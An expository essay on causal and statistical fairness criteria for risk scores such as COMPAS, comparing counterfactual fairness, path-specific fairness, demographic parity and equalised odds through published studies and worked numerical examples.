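Whether COMPAS passes depends on which routes a court permits. Plečko and Bareinboim require the effect along a forbidden route to be zero. Along a permitted route, the effect on the predictions must match the effect on actual reoffending. They imagine a court that permits only age and sex. COMPAS then fails on the direct route and on the criminal record, but passes on age and sex, where the two effects, 3.8 and 3.2 points, are too close to tell apart. If the court also permitted the criminal record, the target for that route would rise from zero to about 5 points. COMPAS would probably still fail at 7.7, but a redesigned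 score could keep much of COMPAS's reliance on prior offences.

The record also matters most for prediction. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), which groups the variables in the same way, removing the record's effect lowers a recidivism predictor's AUC by around 12%. Removing the spurious effect lowers it by 6%, and removing the direct effect barely reduces it. Nabi and Shpitser's model lost nearly four points of accuracy when they removed race, perhaps because the model didn't include juvenile record or charge and race partly stood in for them.

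A score that does not use race can still show a "direct" effect of race, because "direct" here means only that the effect bypasses the variables in the graph. COMPAS also uses other information, such as criminal associates and drug involvement, that neither graph includes. If race affects those answers, the effect will appear to be direct, and adding them to the graph would reclassify some or all of the 6 points as an indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe's predictions clearly violate the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the protected attribute itself to make a decision. Their estimate is weak evidence of a violation, because it cannot separate the use of race from the use of a feature that race affects but the graph omits.

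### A graph in which race has no effect

Elias Bareinboim also co-wrote a study with a very different result. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used an algorithm to search for causal graphs compatible with the statistical relationships in the COMPAS data. They then ruled out arrows that made no sense, such as one from prior offences to race, and allowed hidden common causes wherever the search left them possible. In the finished graph, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, and the two are connected only through unmeasured common causes.

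The graph sets the direct and indirect effects of race to zero, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by construction. Yet black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than everyone else to score above 5. With those effects at zero, the whole gap counts as a spurious effect, which Rho and colleagues estimate at 23 to 28 points. They argue that such an effect is still unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it to penalise black people.

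In Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis, race causes about 14 of the 17.5 points of the gap, while in this one it causes none. The data alone do not show which analysis is right. Race and prior arrests would be correlated if race affected arrests, but also if something else affected both. People have their race from birth, so a common cause would have to come earlier, such as where their parents lived. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to have no hidden common causes. Anyone who believes that police treat black and white residents differently will find it hard to accept a graph in which race has no effect on arrests.

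When a graph allows both real effects and hidden causes, the data may not show even whether an effect is positive or negative. Rho and colleagues therefore sample many models that fit the data and report the range of answers. For the indirect effect of being male rather than female, the 95% interval runs from a 6 percentage point decrease in the chance of a high score to a 17 point increase. The interval for race is much narrower only because the graph rules out most of the possibilities.

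### Satisfying two models at once

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, accept that experts will disagree about causal models and try to build predictors that are fair under several of them. Requiring exact counterfactual fairness under all of them is usually too strict. In the earlier invented example, heavier policing added two arrests to the record of everyone in a group, but a second expert might think it added only one.

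A group member with five arrests would have had three as an outsider according to one expert, and four according to the other. To satisfy both experts, the court must give this person the same prediction as outsiders with three arrests and outsiders with four. Likewise, a group member with six arrests must get the same prediction as outsiders with four and outsiders with five. The same reasoning applies all the way up the scale, so the only predictor that satisfies both experts gives everybody the same score.

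Russell and colleagues therefore let predictions change by up to a small amount, ε. A score that subtracts one and a half arrests from each group member's record is wrong by half an arrest whichever expert is right. If each arrest adds ten percentage points to the predicted risk, the prediction changes by at most five points, so the score stays within the limit for both experts when ε = 0.05. When a causal model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual record, Russell and colleagues also allow the change to exceed ε with a probability of up to δ.

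Russell and colleagues wrote two causal models for the COMPAS data. In both, race, age and two hidden traits, juvenile and adult criminality, affect the defendant's record and COMPAS score. The models differ in whether the record also affects the score directly. They then trained classifiers to predict reoffending, with a penalty whenever switching race under either model changed a prediction by more than ε. They increased the penalty until the change was within ε under both models for at least 95% of defendants. Even with a small ε, the classifiers were significantly more accurate than one that gave everybody the same prediction, and accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased. But the guarantee covers only those two models, and both assume that criminality is independent of race.

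### What more data could not settle

Data can rule out some causal graphs. For example, a graph with no connection of any kind between race and age implies that the two are uncorrelated, but in Broward they are correlated. Even an ideal experiment, however, would leave some questions about individuals unanswered.

Suppose researchers could randomly assign people to light or heavy policing. Under light policing, half end up with one arrest and half with three. Under heavy policing, half have three and half have five. Heavy policing may add two arrests to everybody's record, or it may add four for people who would otherwise have had one and none for people who would have had three. Both explanations fit the results, because each person experiences only one kind of policing. But a heavily policed person with five arrests would have had three under light policing if the first explanation is right,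 and only one if the second is.

Silva describes a version of this problem where records in each group follow a bell curve. The averages and spreads of the two curves can be estimated from data, but the correlation between the records the same person would have had in each group cannot, and a predictor's fairness can depend on that correlation. Silva notes that the statistician Philip Dawid regards assumptions about such correlations as metaphysical, although Dawid accepts that some questions cannot be answered without them.

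Analysts can use sensitivity analysis to find out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their answer. In the invented example, the fair score was X − 2A, which assumes that policing caused the whole two-arrest difference between the groups. Suppose that a hidden common cause of group membership and arrests, such as the region where someone's family settled, accounts for c of those two arrests. Leaving the group would then remove only 2 − c arrests from a person's record. A group member with five arrests has a fair score of 3, but their counterfactual score is 3 + c. If the court flags scores of 4 or more, its decision about this person would change only if the hidden cause explained at least half of the difference. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues have shown how to calculate the largest error of this general kind for a given amount of hidden confounding, but the analyst still has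 to judge how much confounding is plausible.

*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) measures how much two observers with different causal models disagree. It simulates two loan officers who assess the same 300 applicants from a German credit data set. Their models differ by one arrow, from gender to credit risk. The officer whose model includes the arrow approves 24% of women and 83% of men, while the other approves 44% of women and 61% of men. They disagree about 65 of the 300 applicants. Their predictions are almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.563 and 0.555, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either model.

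The officers also disagree about the effect of changing every applicant's gender. If all the applicants were women rather than men, the approval rate would be 45 percentage points lower under one model and about 10 points higher under the other. These differences would probably be smaller with better predictors. Both models are barely better than guessing, and many of their probabilities are close together, so a small shift can move many applicants across the approval threshold.

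Álvarez concludes that bias is "situated", meaning relative to an observer's causal model, and avoids assuming that any one model is correct. This conclusion seems too strong for the policing example. Evidence can settle whether police patrol one area more heavily than another, even if nobody can establish exactly which arrests a particular resident would have avoided.

### Can race change while the person stays the same?

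Some critics think choosing the right arrows would not solve the problem. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, partly in joint work with the philosopher Lily Hu, objects to treating race as a trait that could be switched while the rest of the person stayed the same. A causal graph treats race, neighbourhood, policing and criminal record as separate variables connected by arrows. But being black in the United States may partly consist in living with segregation and in how police and employers respond. If so, segregation is part of what race is, not an effect of it, and drawing an arrow from race to neighbourhood would be a mistake, like saying that being a widow causes a woman to have lost her husband.

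The objection also creates a problem for calculating counterfactuals, which requires holding a person's background factors, U, fixed while changing their race. A Broward defendant who had been white instead of black might have had different parents, gone to a different school and had different experiences with the police, so it is unclear which facts about the defendant would be left to serve as U. An analyst could change something much smaller, such as the race a police officer perceives, but this would leave out most of the ways race affects someone's life.

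Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out at once. For a Broward defendant, these might include growing up on a street with fewer police patrols and getting a warning instead of an arrest at 16. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because plausible causal chains from race to an outcome are what allow people to say that unfairness is real.

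This reply is most convincing when someone spells out the interventions. One could ask what a defendant's score would be if police had perceived the defendant as white in every past encounter. Name-swap experiments also manipulate perceived race, but only for one decision. The perceptions that matter most for a COMPAS score came earlier, when officers decided whom to stop and arrest. The question about past encounters is clearer than one about what would have happened "had the defendant been white", but it leaves out segregated housing, and including that could produce a different score.

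American courts already ask a limited version of the counterfactual question. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 employment discrimination ruling in which an appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". They interpret this as a test for direct effects, so it would miss any effect of race on a defendant's arrest record, as a name swap would.

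Silva is more dismissive of the objection, calling it an "old favorite zombie". In Silva's summary, the critics argue that race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all, so no aspect of race can meaningfully be called a cause. That conclusion does not follow, since an officer's perception of race can cause a stop whether or not anyone could change race as a whole. Silva also repeats a jibe that many statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. The jibe may be relevant to their motives, but it does not answer their argument. Critics can accept that perceived race causes stops and still object to a graph in which one variable called "race" stands for all of its aspects.

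The COMPAS studies lend this last objection some support because they define the race variable differently. Nabi and Shpitser compare only black and white defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim group Hispanic defendants with black defendants, while Rho and colleagues group them with white defendants.

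## Is counterfactual fairness the same thing as demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness depends on the score a defendant would have had as a member of another race, which nobody can observe and experts disagree about how to model. An auditor can check demographic parity just by counting who was flagged in each group. If the two criteria were equivalent, the auditor could test for counterfactual fairness the same way, without a causal model.

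### When counterfactual fairness guarantees equal rates

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, which is half of the equivalence, if the protected attribute is unconfounded, meaning that it shares no hidden causes with people's other features. The background factors U then have the same distribution in every group, and so does any score based on U alone. In the invented policing example, U is the number of arrests a person would have had without heavier policing. If U has the same distribution in both groups, any threshold on U flags the same share of each group.

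The proof also covers counterfactually fair predictors that use other inputs:

1. Counterfactual fairness requires that people in group a with record x have the same chance of a flag as they would have had in group a′. Averaging over all the records in group a gives P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = 1 | A = a).
2. If A is unconfounded, members of group a who were moved into group a′ would have the same flag rate as the people already there, so P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′).
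3. Together these give P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′), which is demographic parity.

Kusner and colleagues proved a narrower version in the appendix to their 2017 paper. Their lemma assumes that a person's group and features determine the background factors exactly, and that any recorded variables the predictor uses are independent of the group once those factors are known.

A score can miss demographic parity when it uses estimates of the background factors instead of their exact values. In the version of the example where heavy policing adds either one arrest or three, suppose that everyone's U is 2 or 4, with 2 twice as common. Outside the policed group, U can be determined from the record. Inside it, half the members have five arrests, which is consistent with either value of U, and averaging over the two gives them a score of 2.67. A court that flags scores of 4 will flag a third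 of outsiders but only a sixth of group members. The averaged score misses parity because it is not quite counterfactually fair. A group member who scores 2.67 would have scored 2 or 4 outside the group. The FairLearning algorithm averages its predictions in a similar way, so it can miss both criteria when U can't be determined from the records.

### The claim that parity is enough

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. One of their theorems is the result above, which assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute A. In the other, they start with any predictor that satisfies parity and build a causal model around it. They define the background factor U as the original predictor's output and let a new predictor return U unchanged. Parity makes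 U independent of A, as a background factor should be, and changing A does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

This construction works for every predictor that satisfies parity, including very bad ones. One example is the county described earlier, which uses COMPAS for black defendants and flags white defendants at random with probability 0.588. In Rosenblatt and Witter's model, the flag becomes a trait of the defendant that race does not affect. But the county's predictor is not counterfactually fair under any plausible causal model, because a black defendant whom COMPAS flagged would have had only a 58.8% chance of being flagged if they had been white.

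Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six algorithms on the law school data. To test for parity, they divided the students into four groups by race and sex, ranked all the predictions together, and checked whether the groups' average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. A small p-value from this test is evidence against parity.

| Algorithm | Method | p-value for parity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
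| Full model | Uses every feature, including race and sex | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| "Level 1" | Leaves out race and sex | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | Uses inferred knowledge | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | Uses residuals of GPA and LSAT | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Standardising | Rescales each group's predictions to the overall average and spread | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Quantile matching | Gives each student the overall grade at their percentile within their group | 0.998 | 0.921 |

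The two simple parity methods have a practical advantage for anyone who wants parity, because they need no causal model and had slightly lower error than Level 2, the only causal method that passed the test.

The comparison is weaker evidence about counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva points out that "Level 1" here is only fairness through unawareness, whereas the original Level 1 excludes every descendant of the protected attribute. Level 3 is counterfactually fair only if its equations are right. If they were, and race and sex were unconfounded, the residuals would have the same distribution in all four groups. A test of this for the LSAT residuals gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the problem is probably the causal model.

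Another reason Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the simple methods is that they keep students within each group in the same order as the full model does. Levels 2 and 3 changed the order within a sample of 40 black men. Silva answers that methods using different information will rank people differently when grades are this hard to predict. Silva also found that the full model's ranking of 40 black students matched their actual grades poorly, which gives little reason to preserve that ranking.

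### A score whose fairness no data can reveal

Silva's main counterexample uses the same standardising method, apart from the choice of units. Suppose each person has two potential records, X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1. Both follow bell curves, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and a correlation of ρ between them. Group membership is unconfounded. The score is

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

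the number of standard deviations by which a person's record exceeds their own group's average. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so it satisfies parity at every threshold.

Now take someone in group 0 with a score of z. In group 1, their score would have come from a bell curve with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires it to have been exactly z, which happens only if ρ = 1. For a person who scores 2, and a court that flags scores above 1.5, the possibilities include these:

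| Correlation ρ | Average counterfactual score | Chance of a flag in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 7% |

Neither data nor an experiment can reveal ρ, because each person has only one of the two records.

A correlation of 1 means that everyone would keep their rank if their group changed. The equation X = 2A + U implies this, since each person's U is the same in both groups. Under that equation, any linear score that uses X and satisfies parity must be a multiple of X − 2A, plus a constant, so it is counterfactually fair. Parity is enough in that case only because the equation already specifies what X would be if a person's group changed.

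With yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity can leave almost complete uncertainty about counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, sort people into four types: flagged in either group, flagged in neither, flagged only in group 0, and flagged only in group 1. Suppose a court flags 49.2% of each group without using a lottery. If the attribute is unconfounded, equal rates require only that the last two types be equally common. Infinitely many models fit these rates, but only the one in which neither of those types exists is counterfactually fair. At the other extreme, each of the two makes up 49.2% of the population, so 98.4% of people would have had the opposite result in the other group.

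Rosenblatt and Witter show that for every predictor satisfying demographic parity, there is some causal model under which it is counterfactually fair. They choose that model themselves, and they acknowledge, citing *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, that parity can fail to guarantee fairness under a given model. Silva shows that the same predictor can be unfair under another model that fits the data equally well. The two results are compatible, but Silva's is the one that matters to an auditor, who wants to know how race affected actual defendants and cannot learn this from a model designed to make the predictor look fair.

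*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence of counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as established, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

### Fair scores with unequal flag rates

Even the implication Silva accepts, that counterfactual fairness leads to demographic parity, fails if the protected attribute is confounded. Suppose a court flags everyone under 25, and 30% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants are under 25. Changing a defendant's race would not change their age, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but the flag rates differ by ten percentage points. Rho and colleagues' causal graph for COMPAS is an extreme case, in which the whole racial gap is spurious.

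Path-specific fairness also need not produce demographic parity, because it allows some effects of the attribute. The hypothetical university described earlier admits more men than women overall, although each department admits both at the same rate. If the university regards choice of department as a fair way for gender to affect admission, and its departments do not discriminate, path-specific fairness does not require it to change its admissions.

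### Parity at each level of ability

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that a version of the equivalence does hold. Under the assumptions of their adjustment method, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people with the same hidden trait, such as a student's ability.

Overall parity is weaker, as one simulation illustrates. A feature rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other, so matching the groups' overall distributions pairs the most able people in one group with the least able in the other. The matching eliminated the overall gap in predictions but left a quarter of the original unfairness between people of equal ability.

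On the law school data, the result depended on how the researchers inferred ability. With Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, enforcing overall parity removed 91% of the measured unfairness at equal ability, so the two criteria nearly coincided. With a neural network, enforcing parity made that unfairness more than 16 times as large. The network's estimate of ability probably still reflected race, since predictions based on it alone kept 69% of the original overall gap. Forcing the two groups' predictions to match would then give different predictions to students from different groups with the same estimated ability.

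### How the data were biased matters

Counterfactual fairness can also match criteria other than demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the matching criterion depends on how the protected attribute came to be associated with the outcome. They consider predictors that use only the part of a person's features that the attribute does not affect. The three cases below follow their examples, with invented numbers.

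Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when race affects only how the outcome is measured. Suppose race affects who gets caught but not who offends. In each of two groups of 100, a score flags the 40 people with some trait that race does not affect. Of those 40, 24 reoffend, as do 12 of the other 60. Police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The score satisfies demographic parity because it flags 40% of both groups, but the arrest records make it look more reliable in the heavily policed group, where 18 of the 40 flagged people are rearrested, compared with 12 in the other.

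Selection on the outcome leads to equalised odds. Suppose the data on a disease come only from people who had a laboratory test. Among 100 rich and 100 poor people, 20 in each group are ill. In each group, the test would find a marker in 15 of the 20 ill people and 20 of the 80 healthy people. Every rich person and every ill poor person takes the test, but only half of the healthy poor do. Whether people take the test depends on illness and wealth but not on the marker, so the error rates in the data are equal across the two groups. The flag rates differ because a larger proportion of the poor people in the data are ill.

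Selection on the features leads to what Anthis and Veitch call calibration, where people with the same prediction have the outcome at the same rate in every group. Suppose 90% of people with good financial records repay their loans, as do 60% of those with weak records, whatever their race. A bank approves everyone with a good record. Good records are equally common in two racial groups, but the applicants from one group are 80 people with good records and 20 with weak ones, while those from the other are 50 of each. Approved borrowers repay at the same 90% rate in both groups, but the bank approves 80% of applicants from the first group and 50% from the second.

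| Source of bias | Flag or approval rate | False positive rate | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error (heavily policed, other) | 40%, 40% | 30%, 34% | 67%, 67% | 45%, 30% |
| Selection on outcome (rich, poor) | 35%, 42% | 25%, 25% | 75%, 75% | 43%, 60% |
| Selection on features (first group, second group) | 80%, 50% | 50%, 20% | 86%, 60% | 90%, 90% |

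Anthis and Veitch tested the pattern on real income data, adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. In every case, their counterfactually fair predictor came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching criterion but missed the others by 8 to 82 points.

They state these results as equivalences, so a developer could get counterfactual fairness by enforcing parity, for example. That step assumes faithfulness, meaning that effects of the protected attribute don't happen to cancel exactly. But a developer who enforces parity may create such a cancellation deliberately. Silva's standardised score satisfies parity only because subtracting the group average cancels the group's effect on the record. It is safer to infer the matching criterion from counterfactual fairness than the reverse.

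The results also assume that the attribute is unconfounded and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious", which rules out features that depend on race and also help cause reoffending, as poverty might in Broward. The jail data may also combine unequal policing with selection, and a mixture of biases need not match any of the three cases.

### What Berkeley's admission rates can refute

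Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the protected attribute is unconfounded, so in that case a failure of parity is evidence against counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 8 to 11 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If sex is unconfounded and the data have no selection bias, the admissions process was not counterfactually fair.

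This refutation holds even if a hidden cause affects both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission. State of residence might be such a cause, as the statistician William Kruskal suggested in the 1970s. The proof requires only that sex be unconfounded.

It does not show that admissions committees discriminated, because sex may have affected admission only through the choice of department. For path-specific fairness, which permits that route, the right test depends on whether department and admission share hidden causes. If they do not, one can compare men and women within departments, where the original investigators found no significant differences. If they do, that comparison can mislead, and Bhadane and colleagues use a weaker test. For every department d, the data must satisfy

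P(admitted, D = d | women) + P(rejected, D = d | men) ≤ 1,

and the same inequality with the sexes swapped. A violation would prove that sex affected admission directly.

In data on the six largest departments, every one of these sums was below 0.4. Passing the test by this much is only weak evidence, because a sum can exceed 1 only if a large share of applicants choose the same department. Since each sum is more than 0.6 below 1, the data are compatible with a direct effect of sex of 60 percentage points in either direction in each department. Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these data.

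The two definitions give the same result for a Dutch university that awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of male and 3.68% of female PhD students. The gap persists within academic fields, which would establish unfairness if field and distinction had no hidden common causes. It does not establish unfairness once the analysis allows for such causes.

For COMPAS, the 24-point gap in flag rates rules out counterfactual fairness if race is unconfounded in the Broward data. That assumption is doubtful, since race and age are related among the jailed defendants. But for COMPAS to be counterfactually fair, confounding or selection would have to account for the whole gap, and Plečko and Bareinboim traced only 3.8 points of the 17.5-point gap in their analysis to age and sex.

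## Why can the three criteria not in general hold together?

Demographic parity compares flag rates between groups, while equal opportunity and equalised odds compare error rates. One equation connects these rates. People who are later rearrested make up a share of their group equal to the base rate, and the court flags them at the true positive rate (TPR). It flags everyone else at the false positive rate (FPR). So in any group,

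flag rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

For black defendants in Broward this gives 0.720 × 0.514 + 0.448 × 0.486 = 0.588, and for white defendants 0.523 × 0.394 + 0.235 × 0.606 = 0.348, which are the flag rates counted earlier. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives a more convenient form:

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate.

The difference TPR − FPR measures how much the flags depend on the outcome. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags future arrestees at the same rate as everyone else.

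### Parity and equalised odds

Under equalised odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

gap in flag rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

Parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or the classifier's flags give no information about who will be rearrested. Even a non-random rule can be uninformative in this way. For example, flagging everyone born on an odd date would probably not help a court predict rearrest.

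A classifier with a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 35% for both races in Broward would flag 50.4% of black defendants and 46.8% of white defendants, a gap of 0.30 × 12.1 = 3.6 percentage points. Correcting ProPublica's follow-up mistake barely changes this figure. A more accurate classifier would have a larger gap, up to 12.1 points for a perfect one.

The two criteria still have something in common, because equalised odds makes the gap in flag rates smaller than the gap in base rates. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, points out that TPR − FPR, the ratio of the first gap to the second under equalised odds, lies between 0 and 1 for any informative but imperfect classifier. But COMPAS has a 24.0-point gap in flag rates, twice the 12.1-point gap in base rates. The best equalised-odds rule the county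 could build from the existing labels, with a TPR of 61.6% and an FPR of 38.3%, would reduce the gap in flag rates to 2.8 points.

The equation also helps explain the 24-point gap in flag rates. If COMPAS had the same error rates for black defendants as for white defendants, it would have flagged 38.3% of black defendants, 3.5 points more than the white flag rate. The other 20.5 points come from the difference in error rates. Because of infra-marginality, this breakdown does not show that COMPAS applied a harsher standard to black defendants.

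*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* reaches the same result with a graph. On an ROC plot, all the points that give a group a particular flag rate lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/(base rate), which is −0.94 for black defendants in Broward and −1.54 for white defendants. If both groups have a flag rate of 49.2%, their lines cross only where the true and false positive rates are also 49.2%. Equalised odds requires a point on both lines, and the only one is on the diagonal, where flags carry no information. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, derive the same equation for the gap and call this remaining option "not particularly useful".

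The result also holds for scores. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that a score can satisfy both criteria only if base rates are equal or the score does not help predict the outcome. The same equation applies to each grade from 1 to 10, with the share of people who get that grade replacing the flag rate.

The proof requires a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a court distinguishes no rearrest, rearrest for a minor offence and rearrest for a violent one. The shares of people with these outcomes are 50%, 20% and 30% in one group, and 40%, 40% and 20% in another. If the court flags 20%, 40% and 60% of them respectively in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds for the three outcomes. It also flags 36% of each group, so demographic parity holds, and the flags are informative. The conflict returns if the court merges the two kinds of rearrest, because the true positive rates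 are then 52% in the first group and 47% in the second.

### Parity and equal opportunity

Many summaries state only the conflict with equalised odds, which can give the impression that parity and equal opportunity exclude each other as well. They do not. Equal opportunity, as a court would use it, fixes only the false positive rate. If two groups have the same false positive rate and the same flag rate, the equation requires

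(TPR − FPR) × base rate

to be the same in both. The true positive rates can adjust to make this happen, so the classifier does not have to be useless.

The county could produce such a combination from the existing COMPAS labels. It would keep each black defendant's flag with probability 0.669 and each white defendant's flag with probability 0.931, and it would flag each low-scoring white defendant with probability 0.107.

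| Rate | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 58.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 39.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 48.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

Parity and equal opportunity both hold, but people who go on to be rearrested are now less likely to be flagged if they are black. On average, the rule removes wrong flags from about 267 black defendants and wrongly flags about 97 more white defendants. It also misses 439 more future arrests in total, and the share of correct labels drops from 65.1% to 60.7%.

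Part of this loss comes from using lotteries instead of the scores, but a better method could not remove the gap in true positive rates. The difference TPR − FPR is 18.2 points for black defendants and 23.7 for white defendants. The ratio of these differences, 0.77, equals the white base rate divided by the black base rate. Any informative rule that satisfied both criteria would have the same ratio, so its flags would depend less on the outcome in the group with the higher base rate.

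Even perfect foresight would not change this. A county that knew exactly who would be rearrested could satisfy both criteria with no false positives by flagging 39.4% of each race. It would then flag every white defendant who will be rearrested but only 76.5% of the black ones, leaving 446 people unflagged despite knowing they would be rearrested. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those missed arrests represent.

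*Unravelling the (In)compatibility* describes a similar case, in which a bank preselects mortgage applications. In its example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones would repay. At one setting, the bank selects 35% of each group and 30% of those in each group who would default, but it selects only 45% of the experienced workers who would repay, compared with 80% of the young ones. Another setting satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, which for a lender means equal true positive rates. The bank then selects 30% of each group and 70% of those in each group who would repay, along with 10% of the experienced workers who would default and 26% of the young ones.

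Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, prove that parity can be combined with either error rate alone. They also list parity and both error rates together as "possible", which seems to contradict the result above. But their equations for this combination make the true positive rate equal to the false positive rate, so the classifier is useless. They count a combination as possible if each entry in the table of correct and incorrect predictions can still vary over some range. They intended this test to exclude useless classifiers, but a useless classifier can pass it by flagging any share of people from 0% to 100%.

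The conflict matters to auditors who can check only parity because they have no reliable record of outcomes. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a check equivalent to parity when it assesses risk profiling for indirect discrimination. If a useful profile passes this check and the groups' base rates differ, an auditor can know, without measuring either error rate, that at least one of them differs between the groups. Failing the check does not show that the error rates differ, since a profile with equal error rates would also fail.

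### Adding counterfactual fairness

If race is unconfounded, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. When base rates also differ, an informative score that is counterfactually fair must have unequal error rates, which violates equalised odds. Which error rate differs depends on how race affects arrests.

In the earlier example of measurement error, police caught a larger share of the reoffenders in one group than in the other. The counterfactually fair score had equal true positive rates, but its false positive rates were 30% and 34%, so it violated equal opportunity.

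The result changes if heavier policing leads to arrests of people who would not otherwise have been arrested. Suppose a court flags 40 people in each of two groups of 100, based on a trait that race does not affect. In the lightly policed group, police rearrest 22 of the 40 flagged people and 18 of the other 60. In the heavily policed group, they rearrest the same numbers, plus one in six of the remaining people, flagged and unflagged alike.

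| Group | Flagged, rearrested | Flagged, not rearrested | Low, rearrested | Low, not rearrested | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly policed | 22 | 18 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 55% |
| Heavily policed | 25 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 30% | 50% |

All three criteria hold in this example, even though the base rates are 40% and 50% and the flags are informative, so they are not logically inconsistent. But their agreement depends on the extra arrests removing the same proportion of flagged and unflagged people from the group who are not rearrested. If police concentrated the extra arrests on people with the trait, or on people without it, equal opportunity would fail. This fits a condition that Anthis and Veitch give for matching counterfactual fairness with a single error rate. For the false positive rate, the condition holds if, among people who were not rearrested,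 nothing connects race with the features the score uses.

If race is confounded, counterfactual fairness guarantees neither parity nor equal opportunity. The earlier rule that flags everyone under 25 is counterfactually fair. Suppose it is applied to two groups of 100 people, with 30 people under 25 in the first and 20 in the second. It flags 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, which violates parity. If 60% of the younger people and 30% of the older people in each group are rearrested, the rule flags 12 of the 61 people who are not rearrested in the first group and 8 of the 64 in the second. The false positive rates are about 20% and 12.5%, which violates equal opportunity.

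The court could equalise these rates by clearing 36% of the young people in the first group at random. A 24-year-old's chance of a flag would then depend on race, so the rule would no longer be counterfactually fair. If the court can use only age and race, it has to give up some of the information about risk that age provides to satisfy both criteria.

Counterfactual fairness can also hold alongside equalised odds, as in the earlier laboratory test example. TPR − FPR was 0.50 in both groups, and the base rates in the data were 20% for rich people and 33% for poor people. By the equation, flag rates must then differ by 0.50 × 13.3 = 6.7 points, which matches the 35% and 42% in that example.

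### Fair error rates, unfair predictions

A score can also satisfy equal opportunity but be counterfactually unfair. In the invented policing example, heavy policing added two arrests to the record of everyone in one group. Suppose that people in both groups would otherwise have had one, three or five prior arrests, and that a court flags anyone with four or more on record.

| Arrests without heavy policing | Record, policed group | Not rearrested | Rearrested | Record, other group | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
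|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

In each group the court flags 15 of the 60 people who are not rearrested, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It also flags 30 of the 40 who are rearrested, and therefore 45 of the 100 people overall, so it satisfies equalised odds and demographic parity. But 30 of the 45 people it flags in the heavily policed group have five arrests on their record and would have had only three without the heavy policing. They would not have been flagged if they had belonged to the other group, so the court violates counterfactual fairness.

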